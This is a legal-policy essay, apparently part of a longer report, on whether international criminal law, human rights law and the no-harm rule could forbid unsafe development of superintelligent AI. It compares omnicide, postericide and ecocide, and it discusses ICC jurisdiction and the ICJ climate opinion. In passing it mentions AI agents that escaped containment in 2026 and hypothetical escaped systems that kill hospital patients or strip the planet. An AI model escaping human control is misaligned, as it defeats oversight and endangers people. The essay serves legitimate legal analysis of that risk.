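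In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government set up, called the NATO campaign "illegal but legitimate". It judged the campaign illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The American lawyer Thomas Franck compared such cases to criminal trials in which a court convicts a person who broke the law in desperate circumstances but sometimes imposes a light sentence. Under this approach, the rule stays in place and the intervening state has to justify itself to other states afterwards. This is more persuasive than creating a new legal right, because no one has to pretend that the Charter permits such force.

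Leniency after the fact still lets the intervening state judge its own case first, and others can review the evidence only after the bombs have fallen. The invasion of Ukraine showed how easily a government can describe an attack as a rescue. Leniency also depends on power, since a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any condemnation of itself. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane suggested instead that a coalition of democracies could authorise preventive force when the Council fails to act, but Lango objects that this would also conflict with the UN Charter.

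Britain is the main state to have turned the argument into a legal test. When it joined strikes on Syria's chemical weapons sites in 2018, it said that a state may intervene without the Security Council's authorisation if three conditions hold. There must be convincing evidence, which the international community as a whole generally accepts, of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress that needs urgent relief. There must be no practicable alternative to force, and the force must be proportionate and limited to relieving the suffering. Few states have endorsed this test. A government that wanted to strike a foreign AI project would find it hard to meet, because it would be acting before anyone had suffered harm and while experts still disagreed about whether the danger was real.

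## Proposals to make endangering humanity a crime: omnicide, postericide and ecocide

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several new international crimes that could serve as models for an AI offence. Omnicide is the intentional destruction of humanity. Postericide is intentional or reckless conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction, and ecocide is grave damage to the environment. None is a crime at the ICC, and ecocide is the only one that governments have formally proposed.

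Human extinction would leave no witnesses, judges or defendants, whereas the Nuremberg judges could hear surviving witnesses and read captured documents. A law against extinction is therefore useful only if police can act while the danger is still growing, so the crime has to be something a person does before the disaster.

National criminal law can punish people before they cause harm in two ways. It punishes attempts and conspiracies, for which prosecutors usually have to prove that the person meant to complete the crime. It also punishes people for creating a danger, whatever they intended. For example, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed an offence. Hardly any AI developer is trying to kill people, so only the second kind of offence is likely to cover unsafe AI development.

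### Omnicide

*International criminal law and the future of humanity* argues that omnicide is distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and that states should adopt a separate convention against it. It calls this urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are advancing fast and could let many governments, and even private groups, cause human extinction on their own.

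The definitions of the existing crimes leave a gap. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone who releases a germ to kill everybody has not singled out such a group. Extermination, a crime against humanity, comes closer. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes the ICC's definition, which refers to "the destruction of part of a population", and killing everyone would meet that description. But a crime against humanity must also be part of an attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation, so a lone biologist could fall outside it.

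Murder is a crime everywhere, so the biologist would be unlikely to go free even without a convention. A convention would be more useful for stopping him early and finding a court to try him. Like the Genocide Convention, it could make conspiracy, incitement and attempt punishable. It could also require its members to prosecute or extradite any suspect they found, as the hijacking and torture conventions do.

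*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which more people want humanity to end. Some want revenge for past genocides or for harm to the environment. Others hope to end human suffering, see killing everyone as the ultimate display of power, or like the idea of a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans. Anyone who built an AI system to end humanity would have the intention that omnicide requires.

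An omnicide convention that requires intent would not cover an ordinary AI developer. Lawyers sometimes treat a result as intended when a person foresees it as virtually certain and goes ahead anyway, although *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* finds that most legal systems still distinguish such cases from those in which the person wanted the result. A laboratory director who thinks a system has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone neither wants that result nor thinks it virtually certain, so the director is at most reckless. To cover such people, the convention would need a lesser offence comparable to manslaughter.

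Some writers use "omnicide" more loosely. An article in The Jewish Independent applies it to environmental destruction, "the killing of everything". The article admits that murderous intent is hard to find in such destruction, and concludes that a new crime needs a new understanding of guilt.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction she means that a process is under way that would wipe out the species if it continued, by killing people either gradually or in a single event. She calls such a process an extinction mechanism. A person commits postericide by creating one or making an existing one worse.

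Whether humanity is near extinction depends on more than the number of survivors. Early humans in Africa once numbered perhaps a few thousand, and disease could have killed them all, though no such threat was imminent. But a tiny future population would be safe if a benevolent AI reliably kept it healthy and able to reproduce.

McKinnon aims the law at near extinction because total extinction is harder to describe as a wrong to anyone. Philosophers have argued that extinction would be terrible because it would end the growth of knowledge, or because people's present projects lose their point if nobody comes after them. McKinnon doubts that criminal courts exist to protect knowledge or projects in this way. Near extinction, however, has victims of a familiar kind, the people who live through it and lose their security. Her idea of security includes food, health and protection from violence,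 and the expectation of still having them tomorrow.

McKinnon treats this security as a good that people share. Suppose the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, persuaded most people to stop having children. If every person had an individual right to security against everyone else, people without children would be violating it and would have a duty to reproduce. She finds that conclusion unacceptable. She prefers to say that collective security allows people to enjoy their other rights, and that the law should deal with powerful people and organisations that wrongfully threaten it.

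McKinnon's two examples concern the climate. In one, an American president who thinks global warming is a hoax leaves the Paris climate agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by seven degrees. In the other, a fossil-fuel company pays for research on reflecting sunlight back into space, which no regulator clearly covers. By 2100 governments are desperate enough to pay the company to use the technique. Temperatures stabilise, but within fifty years the company collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops and the heat returns abruptly. McKinnon does not say who is guilty in either story. The second closely parallels private AI development, because the technology works for a time and the people who deploy it are trying to avert a disaster.

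A person could be prosecuted for postericide before any disaster happened, because McKinnon models the crime on drunk driving. A prosecutor need not show that a particular drunk driver was likely to kill someone, only that the driver's blood alcohol was above the limit. Legislators choose that limit using evidence about how often drivers at different levels cause deaths. She argues that a court trying someone for postericide would likewise ask only whether the person's conduct was of the prohibited type.

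The comparison helps her less than she suggests. Police can measure blood alcohol in minutes, but a court can't tell whether someone has created an extinction mechanism without first settling the scientific dispute that a fixed limit is supposed to avoid. For AI, legislators could fix a limit on something measurable, such as the size of a training run, but they have no casualty figures to base it on. They would also have to decide when a model becomes an extinction mechanism. A powerful model still locked inside its developer's computers may already be one, or it may become one only when it escapes, in which case an arrest would come too late.

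International criminal law has at least a small precedent for a crime of endangerment, although McKinnon says it has none. The ICC can punish unjustified medical experiments on people in enemy hands if the experiments seriously endanger their health, even if everyone survives. McKinnon also cites national law to support punishing recklessness, pointing out that in Britain a man can be guilty of attempted rape if he is reckless about whether the victim consents. Punishing a reckless AI developer would be a larger step. Both intend what they do, but the man is reckless about a fact that exists at the time, while the developer is reckless about what will follow from the work.

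Proponents of any such crime must also explain why foreign courts should be able to try it. The philosopher Larry May holds that an international crime harms humanity when it targets people as members of some smaller group, such as a religion. Postericide would fail that test because its victims are everybody. McKinnon replies that the test is the weakest part of May's theory, and instead uses a theory by Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman. On their account, a state loses its claim to be left alone when it commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights. Under this philosophical argument about what the law should be, a government that let a laboratory endanger the world could no longer object to an international trial of the laboratory's director.

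### Ecocide

The idea of ecocide goes back to the Vietnam War, when American aircraft sprayed herbicides over the forests. In June 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation and led by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow published a definition for the ICC to adopt. Mackintosh (2021), who took part in the panel's work, writes in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that the climate crisis had given the old idea new force.

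The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread, long-term or both. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Under the definition on the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* page, damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. The environment includes the whole earth, its living things, ice, water and air, and outer space.

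An act can be ecocide even if the damage never happens, so ecocide too is a crime of creating a danger. But most ecocides would leave many people alive who could hold a trial. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor lists as examples huge oil spills, the felling of ancient rainforest and the destruction of entire river systems.

Supporters give two main reasons for making ecocide a separate crime. First, Opinio Juris' *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?* (2020) observes that existing international crimes require harm to people, except for a war crime of causing excessive environmental damage, while the harm from climate change is gradual and seems distant. Second, *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* (Mackintosh, 2021) calls severe environmental damage "a crime against everyone" and argues against leaving it to individual states. Campaigners make a similar argument about AI.

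Environmentalists disagree about how far the definition of ecocide should prioritise nature over human interests. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* includes the argument that a separate crime would recognise the destruction of nature as a harm in itself. *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* objects, as its title indicates, that the panel's text still gives too much weight to human interests. The test for wanton acts is open to that objection because it weighs damage to ecosystems against human benefits. An AI developer could also use the test in its defence, since medicines and economic growth would count as benefits.

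Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, first asked the ICC's members to consider the idea in 2019. On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted the panel's definition as an amendment to the Rome Statute. The proposal went to the Working Group on Amendments, which examines such texts before the Assembly of member states votes on them. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo later backed it. Addressing the Assembly in December 2024, Vanuatu pointed to bills in several countries and to the European Union's new law on offences "comparable to ecocide".

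Adoption requires a two-thirds majority, or more than eighty states, followed by ratifications. According to The Brussels Times, it was too soon to expect that majority. In August 2026 Stop Ecocide International was still asking governments, in *For governments and diplomats*, to build support for the amendment, which the members had neither adopted nor rejected. Ecocide remains a proposal after two years even though it has visible victims, a finished text and states willing to sponsor it, and an AI offence would start with much less in its favour.

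### A developer who hopes to succeed

Suppose a developer is trying to build ASI, believes it will probably be safe and wants everyone to benefit. The three crimes would treat that person very differently.

| Proposed crime | Conduct | Mental element | Required result | Fit to an AI developer who hopes to succeed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intention | Extinction, unless a convention also punishes attempt and conspiracy | Very poor, since the developer does not want extinction or think it virtually certain |
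| Postericide | Creating or worsening an extinction mechanism | Intention or recklessness | None | Good if the developer knows the danger is serious and unjustified; poor if he sincerely thinks it negligible |
| Ecocide | Unlawful or wanton acts | Knowledge that severe damage, either widespread or long-term, is substantially likely | None | Partial; depends on damage to the environment, on the odds the developer accepts and, for lawful work, on the expected benefits |

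Ecocide would fit some AI disasters better than others. An escaped ASI that stripped the planet for materials would clearly damage the environment. Ecocide would be harder to apply to an ASI that killed people but did little damage to the environment, although the panel's definition of severe damage includes grave effects on human life.

Postericide is the best model of the three, but liability for it depends on what the developer knew. McKinnon counts people as reckless only if they are conscious that the danger is impermissible and go ahead anyway. Prosecutors would have some evidence of awareness, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But a developer could accept that AI in general carries this risk and still believe that their own project is safe.

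### Uncertain odds

Nobody can calculate the probability that a particular AI project will end in extinction, but McKinnon argues that people often know an action has made an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who says that the exact odds don't matter above a minimal likelihood if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. The way it would come about must be well understood, and the conditions for it must be building up. The costs of prevention must not be excessive.

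Small risks can also add up. McKinnon cites the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Over a century, that gives a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Nobody had measured the annual risk, but the calculation needed a figure for it.

It is hard to show that AI meets Shue's second condition. McKinnon herself distinguishes environmental dangers, whose workings science understands, from technological ones, including AI, for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. Campaigners can answer that the evidence has improved since 2017, and point to the agents that broke out of containment in 2026. Those agents showed that a system can escape, but not that an escaped system could destroy humanity. McKinnon also leaves costs aside, and a ban on ASI might mean giving up large medical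 and economic benefits.

Shue's test also serves a different purpose from criminal law. He was asking when governments ought to spend money on prevention, which they can reasonably do while experts still disagree. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor would have to prove that the danger was real and serious, though not that extinction was going to happen, and the defence could call respected scientists to dispute the danger.

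The law must also make clear in advance what it prohibits. One contributor to the ICC Forum argues that the ecocide definition fails this test because words such as "wanton", "severe" and "widespread" have no objective boundary. Karnavas, in *Ecocide*, is equally doubtful and asks exactly what conduct and state of mind the crime would require. The panel did define those words, and the Rome Statute already uses some of them in its war crime on environmental damage, but the ICC has never convicted anyone of that crime. The term "extinction mechanism" would be even vaguer than the words in the ecocide definition.

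### Many contributors and lawful work

Almost everyone has contributed to climate change, and it would be absurd to prosecute them all. McKinnon agrees that people who burn fuel in their daily lives do nothing wrong. She would reserve the crime for individuals and organisations with unusual influence, and expects that states and large companies would usually be involved. She does not think this makes postericide unusual, because international courts regularly convict individuals for their part in what a group did.

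Her answer works better for AI than for the climate. Many people contribute to an advanced model, from chip designers to paying customers, but a few executives decide whether to begin the largest training runs. Their best defence is that less careful rivals would build ASI anyway, so taking part makes the world safer and justifies the risk. Some developers may be right, but every competitor can make the same argument. A court that accepted it from one would find it hard to refuse the others, and the race would continue with nobody held responsible.

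Unsafe AI development is also legal in most places, and governments often fund it, but neither the ecocide nor the postericide proposal treats this as decisive. Ecocide covers "unlawful or wanton" acts, so it can include acts that local law permits. McKinnon's case for postericide relies on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view that the acts criminal law declares to be public wrongs were already wrong. The Nuremberg Charter likewise punished crimes against humanity whether or not they broke local law. However, everyone at Nuremberg knew that murder was wrong, whereas an engineer who trains a model with a government grant has had no such warning about that work. A fair law would apply only to future work and would clearly distinguish permitted projects from forbidden ones.

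### Whether prison would deter anyone

When Vanuatu submitted its amendment in 2024, its climate envoy, Ralph Regenvanu, told RNZ (2024) that recognising the crime could "deter further destruction". The threat of prosecution might well deter company directors, who have careers and reputations to lose and want to travel freely. It would do little to deter someone who wants everyone dead and expects to die too. An omnicide law could still be useful against such a person, because police could arrest him while he was preparing.

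McKinnon is less confident about deterrence than the ecocide campaigners. She worries that rich and powerful people would respond to a law of postericide by hiding what they were doing, which could make the danger worse. The problem is more serious with AI because recklessness depends on being aware of the risk. A laboratory that tested its models thoroughly and recorded its fears would be collecting evidence against its own directors, while one that never looked for dangers would have less to hide. Legislators could reduce this incentive to avoid testing by punishing companies that skipped compulsory safety tests, but then they would be relying on ordinary regulation as much as on the new crime.

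McKinnon also fears that the change could weaken an already fragile system of international criminal law. That risk has grown since she wrote. The United States has imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors since 2025 over cases involving Americans and Israelis, and it would be unlikely to welcome charges against the heads of its leading technology companies. McKinnon accepts that these practical dangers could be a good reason to leave the law as it is, even if her argument for the crime is sound.

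## Whether existing international law already forbids unsafe AI development

No treaty names unsafe AI development as a crime, but broader rules might already cover some of it. A prosecutor could try to charge a developer with a crime that the International Criminal Court can already try, or one government could complain that another has broken a duty by letting the work go ahead. The prosecution would almost certainly fail unless the developer meant to kill people. The complaint has a stronger legal basis, because states have duties to protect life and to stop activities on their territory from harming other countries. No international court has yet applied those duties to AI that might escape human control.

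### A developer on trial in The Hague

Suppose a company's AI system escapes and disables hospitals in several countries, killing thousands of patients. The director had read her staff's warnings that something like this could happen, and she went ahead anyway. This is an easier case for a prosecutor than one where nobody has yet been harmed. Even so, crimes against humanity is the only plausible charge among the ICC's four crimes. War crimes require an armed conflict, aggression requires a state's use of force, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a particular group.

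Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, acts such as murder and extermination can be crimes against humanity only if they form part of a widespread or systematic "attack directed against any civilian population". The attack need not be military. But when ICC judges sent the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial in 2009, they held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack and not its incidental victims. The patients in this example are incidental victims, because their deaths served no purpose of the director's.

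A crime against humanity requires a state or organisational policy of attacking civilians. When the ICC allowed an investigation into election violence in Kenya in 2010, its judges disagreed about which organisations can have such a policy. The majority asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul, dissenting, required something that resembled a state. A large AI company might pass the majority's test, but its policy would be to build a product, and the ICC's rules require the organisation to actively promote or encourage an attack on civilians. A failure to take precautions qualifies only in exceptional cases, when the organisation deliberately holds back in order to encourage an attack.

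Article 30 is just as hard to satisfy. Unless another provision sets a different standard, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. For a result such as death, she must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which the judges have read as virtual certainty. A director who was only reckless does not meet this standard. The draft that went to the Rome conference in 1998 defined recklessness, but negotiators left the definition out of the final text.

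One exception, article 28 of the Rome Statute, comes close to a recklessness standard. A civilian superior can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. But the subordinates must have committed a crime that the ICC can try. Engineers who meant no harm have not committed one, and the court cannot convict an AI system, because it is not a person.

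Article 25 of the Rome Statute prevents the International Criminal Court from prosecuting companies. France proposed including them during the negotiations in Rome, but the proposal failed, partly because many countries did not recognise corporate crime in their own law. Judges also could not extend the statute's existing crimes to cover a new danger, because Article 22 forbids them to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

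Territory might be less of an obstacle than it appears. ICC judges allowed an investigation into the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had to flee into Bangladesh, a member state. Prosecutors could similarly argue that deaths in a member state's hospitals bring an American director within the court's jurisdiction. The comparison is imperfect because crossing a border is part of the crime of deportation, and the director would still lack the required intent.

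The Rome Statute would cover someone who deliberately used an AI system to kill civilians as part of an organisation's plan. National law is more useful against a reckless director, because many countries punish manslaughter or gross negligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that if an AI system killed people without ending humanity, human rights law would oblige the state to investigate and prosecute those responsible. It adds that developers who build a system knowing they cannot predict what it will do should bear more responsibility rather than less. Article 30 of the Rome Statute has nearly the opposite effect, because the developers' uncertainty helps their defence.

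### The court as a model for enforcing a moratorium

In a February 2025 post for Opinio Juris, Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, assumes that states have agreed on a moratorium, such as a worldwide cap on the computing power that developers may use, and asks how they could enforce it. He does not claim that unsafe AI work is already an international crime. Most proposals borrow from arms control. Pearce thinks the comparison may work for verification but is weaker for enforcement, because private companies are likely to do most of the AI development, so he turns to the International Criminal Court (ICC).

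Pearce would borrow two features of the Rome Statute. One is complementarity, the rule that gives national authorities the first chance to deal with a case. With this rule, the drafters of an AI treaty would not need to invent their own for deciding who goes first. The other is Part 9, which obliges members to help the court, for example by arresting suspects and handing over evidence. A company that broke a moratorium might have its data centres in one country, researchers in another and head office in a third, so investigators would need help from all three.

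Pearce wants international oversight mainly because of what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". A company could do forbidden work in a country with weak rules and then sell the results in a country with strict ones. No national regulator could reasonably inspect everything the company does worldwide. He wants the treaty to include penalties and cites the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of 35 million euros for prohibited systems.

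Besides conceding the mismatch over companies and gravity, he calls it "improbable" that states would find it politically feasible to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. He argues for copying the ICC's methods, but even these have a mixed record. The ICC has no police force. Mongolia, a member, received President Putin in September 2024 without arresting him, and Hungary did the same for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025. If members will not carry out an arrest warrant for war crimes, they may well protect an AI company that employs their citizens and supplies their armies.

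Complementarity would also work badly where a government supports the project, because an international prosecutor could step in only after showing that the national proceedings were a sham or that there were none. Showing this would at least be possible under a moratorium, since the work would break rules that the home state had accepted, but without a moratorium neither the national nor the international court would have a rule to enforce.

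### From precaution to the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published in March 2025, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden derive a state duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the right to life. A state's breach of that duty would not depend on a developer's intent.

Druzin and his colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies even when scientists disagree about whether a threat exists at all, as they do about AI and extinction. They distinguish this from cases where scientists agree that a risk exists, and from cases where scientists accept the risk but cannot say how likely it is. The principle's best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

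The Rio wording concerns the environment, so the three professors use other agreements to extend precaution to AI. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets governments restrict food imports while the evidence is incomplete. They conclude that precaution now covers dangerous technologies in general. They also cite rulings that count against this conclusion. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges wrote that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", and in 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had recognised it as general or customary law. The law of the sea tribunal came closer to recognising it in 2011, when its seabed chamber saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

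It is also unclear whether precaution obliges a government to act or only excuses it for acting. The same seabed chamber supported an obligation when it held that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But the mining rules it was interpreting already mentioned precaution, and no comparable rules exist for AI. Druzin and his colleagues find it logical to go further and make developers prove that a system is safe before they sell it. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The ICJ declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

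The weaker reading could still help a cautious government. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges upheld a French ban on asbestos and said that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned the sale of a foreign AI model could cite that ruling if the developer's government brought a trade complaint. Precaution is therefore more useful to a state defending its own restrictions on AI than to one trying to make another state adopt them.

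Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain and large while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. They often draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that a strong precautionary principle would paralyse governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, where he favours a large margin of safety. This answers the case for always waiting, but it leaves open how much medical or economic progress a government must give up, and Sunstein still wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measure.

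Precaution alone would be hard to bring before a court, so the argument relies on the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in a general comment adopted in 2018 that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and may break this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee endorsed precaution by name only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and his colleagues extend the argument to AI, reasoning that the Covenant is concerned with threats to life in any form.

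The European Court of Human Rights has said that, for dangerous activities, such a duty requires a state to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity and to make those who run it take practical safety measures. For AI, this could mean licences for the largest training runs, inspections and a power to stop work. It would not necessarily mean a ban, because the court leaves governments some choice in how they meet the duty. A state with a serious licensing system might fulfil its duty even if campaigners thought the work it licensed was reckless.

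The decisions themselves give less support than the general statements do. In one leading case, the court held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people in 1993. An expert report had warned the authorities of that danger almost two years earlier, whereas experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also cites a 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The Committee found that Australia had breached the islanders' rights to home and culture, but not their right to life, partly because that timeframe left time to act. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to act on ASI.

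The Covenant does not bind companies, so the duty falls on the state that hosts them. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States is a party, but it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. Litigants therefore have the fewest forums in which to bring claims against the countries with the most advanced laboratories. Druzin and his colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. That may establish the duty, but litigants would still need a court with the power to enforce it.

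Human rights treaties also mostly protect people under a state's own jurisdiction, so they may not protect a Kenyan or a Norwegian whom an American system might kill. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that states can be responsible for significant environmental harm to people abroad if it comes from activities under their authority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this reasoning directly to AI. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected similar reasoning when six young Portuguese sued 32 other states over their emissions. It refused to hold that a government has jurisdiction over everyone its emissions affect.

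### Harm across a border

Another duty avoids this difficulty because states owe it to one another. A state may not knowingly let people use its territory to injure other states. In 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle in 1949, after mines off Albania killed British sailors. It found that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships.

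The no-harm rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning the care that a reasonable government would take given what it knows and how great the danger is. It does not make the state pay for every injury. A private company's conduct is not usually the state's own act, but the state breaks the rule if it fails to supervise the company properly.

The International Law Commission set out the details in 2001, in articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which fits the concern about AI better than almost anything in human rights law. A government must authorise the activity in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed, which for ASI would be every state. It may have to suspend the work for a reasonable time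 during consultations.

The articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The drafters used this phrase to exclude purely economic effects. Deaths from a failed power grid might qualify, but stolen data or a crashed stock market probably would not. The articles also apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit. They are based on the premise that dangerous work may continue under supervision, so they are a poor basis for arguing that nobody may build ASI.

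A government can nevertheless break the procedural part of the duty before anything goes wrong. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along its river border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. One can infer that a state would commit a similar breach if it let a laboratory attempt ASI with no independent risk assessment, but no international court has ruled on this. The danger to other countries would be larger than from a road, but the evidence for it would be far more contested.

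Cooperation is another part of the duty. When Ireland tried in 2001 to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the law of the sea tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks, but it did not order Britain to keep the plant closed. Neighbouring states might likewise win the right to question an AI laboratory about its risks, but not to shut it down.

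A smaller incident could test the rule before ASI does. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. If an American company's system broke into the portal from the United States, Australia could try to invoke the no-harm rule. It would have to show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger and took too little care, and that the harm was significant enough for the rule to apply.

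### The climate opinion of July 2025

Traditionally, the injured state has enforced the no-harm rule. The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 considerably widened who can enforce it. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the judges unanimously found that states owe their duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment *erga omnes* (to the international community as a whole). These include the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which binds states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty.

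Every state can therefore object when another fails in these duties. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that a state that has not been injured may demand that the breach stop and that the other state guarantee not to repeat it, but may not claim reparation for itself. Anyone who seeks reparation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury.

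Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* notes that the opinion also recognises regulation of private business as part of how states meet their obligations. A government cannot avoid responsibility merely because private companies produce the emissions. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary, reports that states must also cooperate with each other in good faith.

The Court's opinion answered questions about greenhouse gases and decided nothing about AI. If it applied to AI, it would be very useful to a state worried about a foreign AI laboratory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* appeared four months before the opinion and could not use it. Extending the opinion to AI therefore requires an inference from the Court's reasons, some of which support the extension while others weigh against it.

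One argument for extending the ICJ's reasoning on climate change to AI is that the judges saw protecting shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas, as a common interest of all states rather than a matter between a polluter and its neighbour. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* quotes their description of climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions". If all states share an interest in the atmosphere because everyone depends on it, they presumably share one in preventing human extinction too.

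One argument against applying the Court's climate reasoning to AI is that the Court could start from decades of treaties and a strong scientific consensus about what greenhouse gases do, and AI has neither. Governments had also already agreed that the climate was a common concern. The word "existential" described the climate problem but did not create a legal category that would include other existential problems. The atmosphere is also shared, whereas a data centre has an owner and sits on one state's territory, although the harm from an escaped system could spread as widely as pollution.

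Under current law, other governments have a firmer basis for complaining about an AI data centre's carbon emissions than about the possibility that the system inside it will kill everyone. An ASI that wrecked the environment would presumably also fall within the opinion, but only because of the environmental damage.

### What every state could invoke today

If a government used AI to commit genocide or aggression, every state could object. But the rules against those crimes apply to any weapon and have little to do with whether the AI was developed safely.

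A claim over a failure to regulate dangerous AI is more doubtful. The best one would combine the right to life with the no-harm rule, and accuse a government of letting a laboratory endanger people everywhere without a licence, an independent assessment or any warning to other countries. Basic human rights are on the Court's 1970 list, and the Human Rights Committee takes the view that every party to the Covenant has a legal interest in the others' compliance. An American failure to protect life might therefore give every party a legal interest, though they would have to establish that the duty covers uncertain AI risks and people abroad. The claim against China would rest on customary law alone. A claim under the no-harm rule against either country, brought by a state that had suffered no harm, would require courts to extend the climate opinion.

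Even a strong claim might not be heard by a court, because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given general consent. A government that believed it had a case could still protest, raise the matter at the UN and demand that the state hosting the laboratory explain what safeguards it requires.

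Some lawyers would rather develop the existing rules than start with a new treaty. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is technology-neutral and that its rules, including due diligence standards and the ban on interfering in other states' affairs, already apply to AI. On this view, governments should work out what the law requires before deciding whether to add to it. The article warns that negotiators seeking consensus might weaken existing protections. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) also doubts broad schemes, and prefers agreements on individual problems, such as autonomous weapons, where states are more likely to agree. Campaigners could reply that preventing ASI is itself an individual problem, though agreement on it would be much harder to reach.

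Koh and Walton base their more urgent call for legal efforts on technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI. These warnings may also matter as evidence. Whether a government exercised due diligence depends partly on what it knew, and a government that has heard the heads of its largest AI companies describe a risk of catastrophe cannot easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

A group of smaller countries could campaign for an ICJ advisory opinion on some of these questions. Vanuatu led such a campaign for the climate opinion, which the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, requested in March 2023. The Assembly could also ask what states must do to prevent AI on their territory from endangering people elsewhere. An opinion would not bind the United States or China, but it could replace an argument by analogy with a statement from the Court. The request could also backfire.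 If the judges found the evidence of danger too uncertain to create a duty, governments that wanted to leave their laboratories alone could cite the opinion in their defence.

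## Draft laws that would create the offence, 2023 to 2026

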